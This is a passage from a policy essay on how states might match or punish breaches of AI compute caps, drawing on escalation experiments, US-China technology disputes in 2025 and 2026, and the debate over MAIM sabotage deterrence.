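*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from deniability, which often occur together. A victim is uncertain when it doesn't know who attacked it. An attack is deniable when the attacker has set it up so that it can disown the act, for example by using a proxy, even if everyone knows who was responsible. Russia's use of soldiers without insignia in Ukraine was deniable in this sense, though there was little doubt about who had sent them.

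Sukin and Hedgecock's participants were cadets at the US Military Academy. Deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to escalate than undeniable ones did, but the cadets preferred less intense responses to them. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this with an escalation ladder. Deniable attacks sit on its lower rungs, where going up one step is easy and risks little, while near the top each further step could be disastrous.

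This differs from the earlier survey, in which covert attacks drew less support for retaliation, but the two studies measured different things in different people. The public in the first was reacting partly to real doubt about the culprit, while the future officers in the second were choosing how far to go after an attack that someone could disown. If both results hold for governments, A would tend to hold back when it was unsure about B's training run, and to respond somewhat more than equally when it was sure but B denied it. A would then often answer a denied run with a slightly larger one, which is awkward because B could not tell whether A had escalated deliberately or misjudged the size of B's run.

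Sukin and Hedgecock also give a reason to doubt that matching deters. If a state attacks through a proxy, hitting the proxy in return does the state little harm. The same problem could arise under a compute cap if a private laboratory broke it with its government's quiet approval, because a sanction on the laboratory might closely match the offence but barely hurt the government.

How people read a denied act depends on who they are. An experiment in *Can you have it both ways?* about a fictional terrorist attack that nobody claimed supports the idea that targets confidently blame someone on limited evidence, partly out of anger, while third parties with the same information may stay doubtful. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that when the culprit is unclear, people also rely on what they already thought of the suspected country. B's officials would probably do the same with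 an unexplained act by A, so a matched response that South Korea would read as limited might look sinister to North Korea.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tests the central disagreement between matching and cross-domain penalties. Their participants choose a response to an attack, whereas legibility concerns how the target interprets the response it receives. Sukin and Hedgecock also treat similar weapons, similar targets and similar damage as alternative signs of a proportional response. This is sensible for their purposes, but a test of matching would have to separate the three.

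The chapter on cyber operations is a little more relevant. It proposes simulated crises in which participants choose from cyber and other options, and predicts that they will be more willing to use cyber tools alone when the rival shows no sign of using them, which is nearly the opposite of a preference for answering in kind. In an earlier survey of 800 people, described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time. Both studies concern what people would do to a rival, not how the rival would interpret it.

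No published experiment appears to directly compare in-kind and cross-domain responses that do equal harm, though one would not be hard to design. Participants could play B's officials, learn that A accuses them of breaking a limit, and then receive either a matched act or an equally harmful tariff, with or without a stated reason and terms for ending it. B would be innocent in half of the cases. The researchers would ask participants what A was punishing, how far it would go and what would make it stop. If stating the reason led participants to answer the same way about the tariff as about the matched act, defenders of cross-domain penalties would have a much stronger argument than their critics.

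A further experiment shows why B's next move would be a poor substitute for those questions. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize had 120 students play 35 rounds of a contest over points, without telling them that a computer simulated their partners. Each player could claim the whole prize or defer, and could also pay to become stronger. In this and a second experiment, aggression deterred the other player when strength was very expensive or very cheap, but not when its price was in between. Participants understood an aggressive move equally well at every price, but their response depended on what they could afford. A government's decision to back down or hit back may therefore reflect its budget more than its understanding of the other side's move.

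### Few cases, and mostly legible ones

The cases are also a biased sample. Historians know about Chengdu and the "mirror" suspension because governments announced them and pointed out the resemblance. If a state answered a hack with a hack and the other side never noticed the connection, neither would have publicized it. Matched responses that failed as messages are therefore the least likely to be recorded, so the known cases probably make matching look like a clearer signal than it is.

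Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, studied a much larger set of crises. They analysed the sequence of actions in 475 international crises since 1918 and estimated whether each kind of action, such as ending economic cooperation or violating a treaty, tended to shorten or prolong a crisis. Two classic theories hold that toughness deters and that it provokes, and they found support for neither in its usual form. They did not measure whether a reply resembled the act before it, but researchers could use their data to look for that resemblance because the data record who did what to whom and in what order.

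Public statements are biased too, because a government that doesn't want to comply benefits from pretending not to understand a punishment or from calling a limited response unlimited. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains when states have reason to be honest. A state that is bargaining wants its rival to know which issue it cares about most, because that is where it wants concessions. A state that is trying to reassure a rival is harder to believe, because the rival knows a hostile state would make the same promises.

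Retaliation over a broken limit involves both bargaining and reassurance. When A says it is punishing B's training run, it is bargaining, and B has some reason to believe it. When A says it will go no further and will stop if B complies, it is trying to reassure B, and that promise is harder to believe from a state that has just harmed B. On this view, B should believe the first statement more readily than the second, whichever kind of response A chooses.

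Open Skies and INF both fit that pattern. Russia and the United States had little trouble identifying what the American measures and Russia's replies were about. The offer to stop did not persuade the other side to give up what it had gained in either dispute, and both treaties ended with each government understanding the other's complaint fairly well.

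## How the United States and China read each other's technology measures, 2025–2026

The United States and China are the two states most likely to need an agreement limiting AI, and since September 2025 they have repeatedly punished each other over technology and trade. They had no agreed AI limits during this period, so none of these disputes was about a violation of one. The disputes still help to test the claim that a penalty in another field is likely to be misread, because the two governments answered some measures in kind and others with different measures, and officials often said in public what they thought the other side was doing.

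These were the main moves in autumn 2025:

| Date | Measure | What the government said it was answering |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | The US extends export restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Firms evading the restrictions through affiliates |
| 9 October | China restricts exports of rare earths, including some goods made abroad | Military misuse of the metals and, by one account, the US rule |
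| 10 October | Trump announces a 100 per cent tariff and controls on software | China's rare-earth rules |
| 14 October | The US starts charging fees on Chinese ships | China's conduct in shipping and shipbuilding |
| 14 October | China starts charging fees on American ships | The US fees |

### An American rule and a Chinese copy

The American rule concerned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Previously, a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary and buy through it. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 September, automatically covers such subsidiaries. The department said it wanted to stop evasion and was adopting an ownership test that the Treasury had long used for sanctions. China saw the rule as an attack on thousands of its companies, coming soon after the two sides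 had held trade talks in Madrid.

On 9 October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, computer chips and jet engines, and on some battery and superhard materials. China based much of their design on American law. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) lists Chinese versions of three American rules: one for foreign goods that contain controlled material, one for foreign goods made with controlled technology, and a 50 per cent rule for affiliates. China had answered an American export restriction with one that took the same legal form but applied to different goods.

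Accounts differ on whether China called its new export controls a response to the American rule of 29 September. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reported that a ministry spokesman presented them as a response to both that rule and the risk of misuse. But in its statement of 12 October, MOFCOM called the controls "normal actions" to improve its own system, and listed the American rule only as one of several grievances. Four days later it said that the controls were not aimed at any country, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025). China may have wanted the United States to see the controls as retaliation even while it denied that they were.

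Trump called China's controls "shocking" and "out of the blue", according to OPB's *Trump threatens tech export limits, new 100% tariff on Chinese imports* (2025). *Officials Blast China Over Rare Earth Minerals, Reflecting Escalated Trade Tensions* (Clayton, 2025) quoted Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying on 15 October that they were "not proportional retaliation" but economic coercion of every country in the world. That phrase could mean that China had retaliated too harshly or that it had not been retaliating at all. Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the rules wildly out of proportion to any recent American trade measure, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Their comparison with American measures is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the rules came out of the blue.

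China probably made its intentions harder to read by copying the form of American export controls. Those controls apply to companies all over the world, so China's did too, and Bessent could describe the dispute as "China versus the world". A restriction on the United States alone would have looked more like a response to an American rule.

The two governments disagreed about whether China had given notice of its rules. MOFCOM said it had told the United States beforehand, through a channel set up for export controls, to reduce the risk of misjudgement. Greer told Fox News that the Americans had learned of the rules from public sources and that China had put off their request for a call. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* asked whether an American official had received the notice and failed to pass it on. That remains unsettled, but a notice sent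 to one office may not reach the people who decide how to respond.

### A tariff that Beijing understood

Trump's response was at least partly a cross-domain penalty. He threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, or sooner, depending on what China did next. His proposed controls on software exports were closer in kind to China's act.

MOFCOM apparently understood the reason for the tariff threat. It treated the threat as a response to its rare-earth rules, but disputed the justification, accusing the United States of a double standard and warning of "resolute measures" if the Americans went ahead. Trump had given his reason in the post announcing the tariff. Although the tariff looked nothing like an export control, the reason for it was at least as clear as the reason for China's near-copy of American law.

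The terms for avoiding the tariff took longer to emerge. On 15 October Bessent suggested that the United States might extend its pause on import duties for longer than the usual three months if China dropped its plan, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025). Greer said that whether the new tariff took effect depended on China. The Washington Examiner's *Bessent and Greer play 'good cop, bad cop' with China trade war* traced the exchange to China's halt in soybean purchases as well as to the rare-earth rules, so a Chinese official who read only that report might have been unsure whether buying soybeans would help avoid the tariff.

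### Fees on each other's ships

The port fees were a much closer match. In April 2025 the US trade office finished an investigation of China's maritime, logistics and shipbuilding industries and announced fees on Chinese-linked ships that would start on 14 October. China responded with fees on American-linked ships that started the same day. In the same statement, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) described its rare-earth rules as normal but called its port fees countermeasures and named the American fees as the cause.

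The statement allows a rough comparison, because the same American officials responded to both measures in the same week. Bessent and Greer attacked the rare-earth rules at length at their press conference on 15 October. Clayton reported no complaint from them that China's port fees were unprovoked or excessive. Bessent did object to an earlier warning, saying that a Chinese vice-minister, Li Chenggang, had threatened to cause "global chaos" if the American fees went ahead. MOFCOM said this distorted the facts, but if Li did give such a warning, the Americans had good reason to expect some response.

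American officials' silence about China's docking fees is weak evidence that they understood them. China produced 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Losing access to those metals would have hurt the United States far more than the fees, so officials might have ignored the fees however they interpreted them.

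China and the United States also disagreed about who was first at fault in the shipping dispute. The United States imposed its fees to punish what it considered unfair Chinese practices, while China said the fees broke WTO rules and a maritime agreement between the two countries. Whatever the merits of that earlier dispute, China was responding to a measure the United States had announced, as it was in the consulate closures in Houston and Chengdu.

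### A truce with matching dates

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a truce. The United States suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions in exchange, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Both sides also suspended their port fees. The negotiators had therefore traded two measures that China had publicly treated as separate. American officials evidently knew by then that China wanted the affiliates rule gone, but they could have learned this by asking during the previous three weeks.

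The consultancy Trivium China (2025) thought Beijing wanted the United States to stop all hostile measures during talks, not only to pause tariffs. If that was right, the affiliates rule was just one of the measures Beijing objected to, and withdrawing it alone would not have satisfied Beijing for long.

The American suspension, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 12 November, does not mention China or a deal. It paused the affiliates rule for a year and scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department estimated that the pause would avoid 245 licence applications, whereas MOFCOM had said that thousands of companies were affected. These figures are not directly comparable, partly because an affected company might give up a purchase instead of applying for a licence. Even so, they suggest that the two governments could differ widely on the size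 of a measure even when its text was public.

They also described the truce differently. The White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls and stop retaliating against American companies, according to a Reuters report in Inside Retail (2026). China had suspended the October rules for a year but kept other licensing requirements. If the United States expected the controls to disappear, it could see each remaining licence requirement as a breach, while China believed it was doing what it had promised.

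As the truce came up for renewal, Bessent and Greer complained that China had not fully met its commitments, including those on rare earths and farm purchases. China complained about new American sanctions on two of its companies over shipments of Cuban oil. Both governments still extended the main suspensions to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the American order, again left out China. MOFCOM gave no details beyond the new date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US trade office also moved to keep its port fees suspended.

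A week later the United States introduced another restriction, requiring chip suppliers to get permission before selling to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department said it was closing a way around existing limits on shipments. China said the rule violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported.

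On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls. The suspension had been about to expire, and letting the ban return would have been an obvious way to answer another chip restriction. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and MOFCOM again reserved the right to respond.

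Bonnie Glaser, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, said of the extension that China had paused restrictions specific to the United States but kept its system of export controls (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The extension could have been a concession, a way to keep the threat of restrictions available for the January talks, or both.

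### The quarrel over copied models

The dispute closest to AI development concerned distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported large-scale attempts to extract their models' capabilities, including attempts by the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On 23 April 2026 the White House released a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the next day.

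The memorandum described the alleged offence clearly but did not specify a punishment. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the administration promised only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the president freeze the assets of those responsible, without requiring him to. The article, which favours sanctions, defends this discretion because a president can bargain with a penalty he is free to withhold. That may be good bargaining, but laboratories that wanted to avoid punishment had to guess what evidence of good conduct Washington would accept.

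Bessent later said that the United States would examine Chinese models for signs of intellectual property theft. In July MOFCOM threatened "all necessary measures" if Washington sanctioned Chinese AI companies, according to *China Imposes Export Bans on European Companies in Retaliation Against EU Sanctions*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe (Abrams, Rathbone and colleagues, 2026). The ministry called the accusations unfounded and said that distillation was common in the industry and that American companies had used Chinese models in similar ways.

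Beijing knew what the United States was accusing Chinese companies of and which penalty it was considering, but naming the offence could not make China accept that it had taken place. The two governments had never agreed to forbid distillation, so they disagreed about the rule as well as the facts. China's warning was as incomplete as the American one, since China said which act would trigger a response but not what the response would be.

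A matched American response, in which American laboratories trained their models on the outputs of Chinese ones, would have made little sense because Chinese developers already release some of their models under licences that let almost anyone use them. This is a practical example of the International Law Commission's point that an injured state may be unable to respond in kind, although it is disputed whether the United States suffered a legal injury.

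### China's countermeasures of June and August 2026

China tied its 2026 retaliation to American action more explicitly than it had tied its rare-earth rules. In June the Pentagon added 65 names, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, to its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. On 22 June China put 10 American entities on its export control list and barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. MOFCOM said the export listings were a response to the Pentagon's action.

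China's response resembled the Pentagon's measure fairly closely. China answered a list of companies with lists of companies, and its 56 listings were not far from the Pentagon's 65, though it does not seem to have presented the totals as a match. China Daily's *Justified countermeasures against unilateral US practices a stern warning* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, also noted that China had limited its response by avoiding sweeping market exclusions and sparing products that American-owned companies make in China. Defenders of cross-domain penalties recommend this sort of explanation, although China was using it to explain a partly matched response.

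Washington's interpretation of the June measures is harder to establish. In late July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, announced bans on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters. If China hoped to discourage further restrictions, it failed, but American officials may have understood the warning and ignored it.

On 5 August China announced a more varied package. Wu and Leung (2026), in *'No choice but to take necessary countermeasures'*, reported that the two main triggers MOFCOM named were an FCC ban on imports of Chinese drones and the addition of 43 Chinese companies to an American list meant to keep out goods made with forced labour. China responded by reviewing drone exports to the United States case by case and banning dealings with six American entities. It also shut a testing company out of China for working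 with the FCC, opened an investigation into imported printing software and office equipment, and restricted who could inspect American factories for Chinese safety certificates.

Some parts of this package were easy to pair with an American act, while others had no obvious counterpart. Even the closest match, a Chinese limit on drone exports, was odd because the United States did not want new Chinese drones and so partly got what it had asked for. But the limit also covered key components and technology, which American manufacturers might still want.

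MOFCOM said that China was acting with restraint, urged the United States to withdraw its measures, and threatened more sanctions if the United States added new measures. The truce continued despite the package, and Bessent announced its extension seven weeks later. American officials may have believed the claim of restraint or had other reasons to keep the truce.

China matched a European Union measure even more closely that summer. On 23 July the EU sanctioned 14 companies from China and Hong Kong over Russia's war in Ukraine. The next day China cited that decision as its reason for banning exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 14 European companies. Abrams and colleagues, who were outside observers rather than European officials, thought China was also trying to show it could control any escalation and to discourage Europe from adopting further trade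 measures, even though the equal number and stated reason should have made the ban easy to recognise as limited retaliation.

### Resemblance, reasons and dates

Public reactions seem to have depended more on whether a government said what it was responding to than on whether its response resembled the original measure. Trump's tariff did not resemble an export control, but China knew what it was for because he had said so. China's rare-earth rules closely resembled American law, but its official statements mostly denied that they were retaliation, and Trump called them unprovoked. China's port fees obviously matched the American measure, and China explicitly gave its reason for them. They caused no visible confusion.

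The resemblance between China's rare-earth rules and American ones also had another explanation. China had been rebuilding its export controls since 2020, often on American lines, according to Abrams and colleagues. A government may copy a rival's legal tools because they work. Lawyers quickly recognized the American source of China's rules, but they could not tell from it which American act China was punishing, if any.

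China raised similar doubts when it gave only a general reason for two regulations it issued in April 2026. The regulations let authorities punish foreigners for disrupting China's supply chains or enforcing foreign laws that China considers unjustified. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, presented them as countermeasures for a time when friction had spread beyond trade. Analysts told Reuters that China was not only retaliating but also building leverage for future disputes. That conclusion was reasonable because the regulations weren't tied to a particular offence.

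Stated end dates are much weaker evidence of how either side understood a penalty. Most penalties had none, and the dates in the truce marked when suspended measures could return. The shared date of 10 January helped connect the affiliates rule to the rare-earth controls, even though the American order never mentioned China. But it did not indicate what either government would have to do to get the other to withdraw its measure permanently.

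None of these comparisons isolates the effect of giving a reason. The rare-earth rules threatened far more harm than the port fees, so American officials had more reason to object to them however clearly China explained itself. Trump could also justify a large tariff more easily if he called the Chinese rules unprovoked. His public surprise may therefore be weak evidence of what his advisers privately understood, especially since the two governments were already talking.

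Domestic politics also makes these measures harder to interpret. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, attributed the chip rule of November 2026 to a controversy surrounding Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If Doshi was right, Chinese officials who read the rule as a response to their own conduct were mistaken.

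Governments also choose when to say what a measure responds to. China could easily defend its port fee as a response to the US port fee, so it had good reason to name the US fee. Worldwide controls on rare earths would have been harder to defend as a proportionate response to a rule about corporate ownership, and calling them retaliation would have undercut China's claim that they served world peace. The clearly explained measures may therefore have been the ones that were easiest to understand without an explanation.

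## What would match a partial breach of an AI limit

A government that names the act it is responding to must still decide how large its response should be. Several responses could count as equal to a small overrun of a compute cap, even though the cap and the size of a training run are both numbers.

In an invented example, a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a laboratory in State B trains a model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B admits the figure but attributes it to an accounting error. State A wants to respond with a breach of the same kind and exactly the same size.

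### Equal computation or equal capability

A's simplest option is to train a model of its own at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the cap by the same 0.3 × 10²⁵. B could compare the two figures and see that they are equal.

A's advisers might object that governments cap computation because more of it usually makes a model more capable, and laboratories differ in how much capability they get from each operation. If A's methods are twice as efficient as B's, A could match B's gain with an excess of only 0.15 × 10²⁵. B would then see a run of 1.15 × 10²⁵ and might think that A was being lenient, or that A had miscounted too. If A went to 1.3 × 10²⁵ instead, B could complain that A had gained twice as much as B had.

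The figure of 0.15 assumes that A measures the gain in what researchers call effective compute, which is the number of extra operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a 30 per cent increase in computation instead improves any model by about the same amount, however good the laboratory's methods are, A would need the full 30 per cent as well. If A only wants a model as good as B's, it could use its methods, which are twice as efficient, to train one with 0.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP without breaking the cap.

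The table gives the size of A's whole run under each approach, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| A's efficiency compared with B's | Same added effective compute | Same percentage over the cap | A model as good as B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Equal | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Twice | 1.15 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Four times | 1.08 | 1.3 | 0.33 |

A state with poorer methods would have the most trouble explaining its response. If B exceeded the cap by 30 per cent and A's methods were half as efficient as B's, A would need a run at 2.6 times the cap to get an equally good model. A could call that catching up, but B would see a response far larger than its own overrun.

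Neither government could be sure which row applied, because laboratories keep many of their methods secret. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it for considerably less money than American laboratories spent on their leading models, and attributed part of the saving to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

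Methods also improve over time, and the conversion depends heavily on how fast. Suppose A's methods are a year ahead of B's. If a year of progress doubles efficiency, A's equal excess is 0.15 × 10²⁵. If it multiplies efficiency by ten, the equal excess is 0.03 × 10²⁵. B would hardly recognise a run 3 per cent over the cap as retaliation, and might well take it for an accounting error.

A could instead measure B's excess by how long a laboratory that obeyed the cap would need to catch up. That would take about four and a half months if efficiency doubles every year, and about six weeks if it grows tenfold a year. The two governments could therefore agree on how many operations B had used and still disagree by a factor of three about its head start.

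Raw FLOP is probably the better unit for a matched response, even though it is the worse measure of what B gained. Both governments can work out 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing each other's methods. When Schelling gave the people in his tax puzzle more details about each other, most of them similarly fell back on equal shares. But A has to be willing to accept a response that equals B's breach in raw FLOP but not in actual gain.

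### Measuring a small excess

B's admission makes the comparison easier. If A had to rely on intelligence, it might estimate B's run at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take 20 per cent. The true figure would then lie between 1.04 and 1.56 × 10²⁵, so the excess over the cap could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.56 × 10²⁵, a fourteenfold range. With an error of 25 per cent, A couldn't be sure that B had broken the cap.

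A large breach is much easier to measure. If A estimated B's run at thirteen times the cap with the same 20 per cent error, the excess would be between 9.4 and 14.6 × 10²⁵, and A could choose a roughly equal response without much difficulty. In a partial breach, the excess is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a modest error in one of them can be larger than the excess itself. Exact matching is therefore least practical for the small breaches where an oversized response would do the most harm.

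Since B claims an accounting error, A can at least start by asking B to hold its next run to 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that the two runs average out at the cap. This would not fully restore the earlier position, because B would keep the larger model. But a government that had really miscounted should find the request easy to accept, while one that wanted the extra capability would probably want it again in the next run.

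### Three runs that each stay under the cap

B might also keep each training run under the cap but exceed it in total. Suppose its laboratory does three runs of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and combines the results into one model. If the treaty counts each run separately, B has complied and A has nothing to match. If it counts all the compute that went into the model, B has used 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and A would match the breach by exceeding the cap by 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

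No compromise between zero and 1.7 stands out. A could choose the midpoint, 0.85, but neither reading of the treaty leads to that number, and B would have no way to guess where it came from. The figure of 1.7 may also overstate what B gained, because three models trained separately and then joined may be less capable than one model trained with the same total computation.

A could avoid the count by copying what B did. It could train three models at 0.9 × 10²⁵ each, combine them and announce the result. B could hardly object without admitting that its own method was a breach, and if B thought the method lawful, it would have no reason to retaliate. The response would match exactly, and the two governments would never have to agree on what the cap means.

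If A copied B's method, the cap would mean much less afterwards. Both states would have shown that they accept combined runs, and either could combine ten next time. A would do better to get the counting rule changed, as the MIRI draft partly does by limiting further training of an existing model. Copying B's method might push B to discuss that change, but it could just as easily lead both sides to prefer keeping the loophole.

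### A report that never arrives

Reporting breaches are easier to match. If B has to report every large training run 30 days in advance and fails to report one, A can withhold a report on one of its own. If B files ten days late, A can do the same, and if B leaves out its estimate of the total computation, A can leave out that figure too. A can also hand over what it withheld as soon as B does, so the response has an obvious end.

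The two reports may still differ in value. B may have hidden its most advanced run of the year while A withholds a report on a modest one, or A may have no run due for several months. But both governments can count reports and days without estimating each other's capabilities.

If B exceeds the computation cap and fails to report it, A could respond in three ways. It could withhold one of its own reports while keeping its runs under the cap. This would be cautious and reversible, but B might conclude that A cared about reporting and was willing to overlook the extra computation. A could instead match both breaches. B could then see which breach each response answered, but A would have broken the cap too. Or A could withhold a report and state that the penalty also covers the overrun, but it would then be relying on its explanation as much as on the resemblance between its response and B's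 breach.

Matching works badly when nobody can predict when a report will be due, as with the AI incident channel that the United States and China are planning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger for a report would be an AI agent accessing websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

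If B used Chan's standard and A used Triolo's, A could consider B's silence a breach when B thought it was allowed. If A responded by withholding an incident report of its own, B could not tell, because a government that withholds a report looks the same as one that has had no incident. To show that it was retaliating, A would have to reveal that something had gone wrong, which is much of what the report would have contained.

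### Acts that resemble the breach less

A may decide that no equal act is available, or that it doesn't want one. Its options can be arranged by how closely they resemble B's overrun:

| Resemblance | Response | Can A match its size to 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Same act | A training run over the cap | Yes, if both sides count operations the same way |
| Different act, same subject | Refusing B's inspectors | No obvious conversion |
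| Different act, same subject | Restricting chip sales to B | Yes, in principle |
| Different act, same subject | Sabotaging B's AI project | Only very roughly, as months of delay |
| Unrelated act | A tariff on cars | Only by putting a price on the extra computation |

Refusing inspectors is clearly connected to the cap, because inspectors are there to check it. If B had turned away A's inspectors, A could match that by refusing the same number of visits. But no particular number of refused visits corresponds to an overrun of the cap. A could cancel one inspection or all of them, and B would learn little about A's intentions from either choice.

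The computation that chips can perform can be estimated fairly well. By the MIRI draft's estimate, sixteen H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two years, so B's excess equals roughly a year's work for 96 of them. At 2025 prices, those chips would have cost about $3 million. A could match the breach by refusing to sell B 96 chips, but that penalty is so small that B might never notice it. A chip restriction would have to be far larger to have any effect, and then it would no longer match the breach.

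The middle group's boundaries are also unclear. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments about AI deterrence, Delaney groups export controls with sanctions as measures that apply pressure without being directly related to AI. That makes sense for export controls in general, but a ban on AI chips seems more closely related to a breach of a compute cap than a ban on machine tools would be. If analysts classify the same measure differently, A can't assume that B will see the connection A intended.

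### Sabotage as a message

Researchers have argued most about the sabotage option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat is meant to deter such bids. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought a devastating reply. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already close to such a standoff. They want to make it more stable, partly by having states say clearly how their responses would escalate.

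Sabotage under MAIM is preventive, so it is not a response in kind. A would use it to stop B from getting something dangerous, whereas a matched training run is a response to something B has already done. B would still have to work out from the sabotage which activity A objected to and whether worse would follow, so A would have to convey the same four messages.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argued that the plan's main weakness was its lack of a clear line that anyone could monitor. Hendrycks had offered one example, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thought this line came dangerously late, since some people expect a recursion to move too fast for a rival to notice and react. A state could also approach it in small steps, because each new model gives human researchers a little more help. And a model built for ordinary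 programming will usually be good at AI research too, so you can't tell from its purpose whether it crosses the line.

MIRI also found the plan circular. States were supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they would need information from those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggested drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where monitoring would be practical.

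Arnold pointed out a problem with that solution in an article in AI Frontiers. Chips and data centres are easier to see than algorithms, but they can mislead. The United States might watch China stockpile chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design because it used an ordinary amount of hardware. Arnold wanted governments to track algorithms, data, talent and energy as well.

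MIRI and Arnold both criticised MAIM but proposed opposing remedies. A limit based on chips makes a breach easier to measure and therefore easier to match, though it may catch harmless projects. Including algorithms and talent would reflect the danger more accurately, but no government could show another that it had exceeded a limit on talent by 30 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility is a danger of any race to build superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They defended recursion as a useful line and said that, in most projections, recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to act. They also denied that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response,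 and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that a line such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to work.

Delaney gave a similar example. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a member shot it down, and he thinks this makes Russia more careful.

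These are fair points about discouraging a breach, because a cautious state will stay well within a vague limit. They are less helpful once a breach has happened. If A penalises B for a run that was 30 per cent too large, B needs to know what size would have been acceptable, and it can't learn that from a vague limit. The cyberattack example is also an easier case than a compute cap, because everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a country, whereas B could exceed a cap by a few per cent without even its own ministers noticing.

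Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that if all other communication fails, the target will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. Delaney noted that a state could start with small acts and leave time to negotiate before doing anything drastic. Escalating gradually could show determination, but it would show much less about what the target had done wrong, since a laboratory does many things at once and a disrupted project may involve a new model, a new data centre and automated research.

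B must also realise that someone has sent it a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the risk of disruption is enough to discourage a project. They may be right about the risk, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send a message. If B thinks its equipment failed on its own, it will repair the equipment and carry on. If it suspects sabotage but can't tell who was responsible, it won't know whose demands to meet.

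B could also make the opposite mistake and respond to a message that A never sent. 杨 and 张 warned in a Chinese-language commentary, *防止一场人工智能世界大战*, that the United States and China may be unable to tell whether harm done by AI was deliberate. They thought this doubt could provoke retaliation or give cover to a deliberate attacker. An accident in B's data centre during a dispute over the cap might therefore look like A's answer.

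### One line or several

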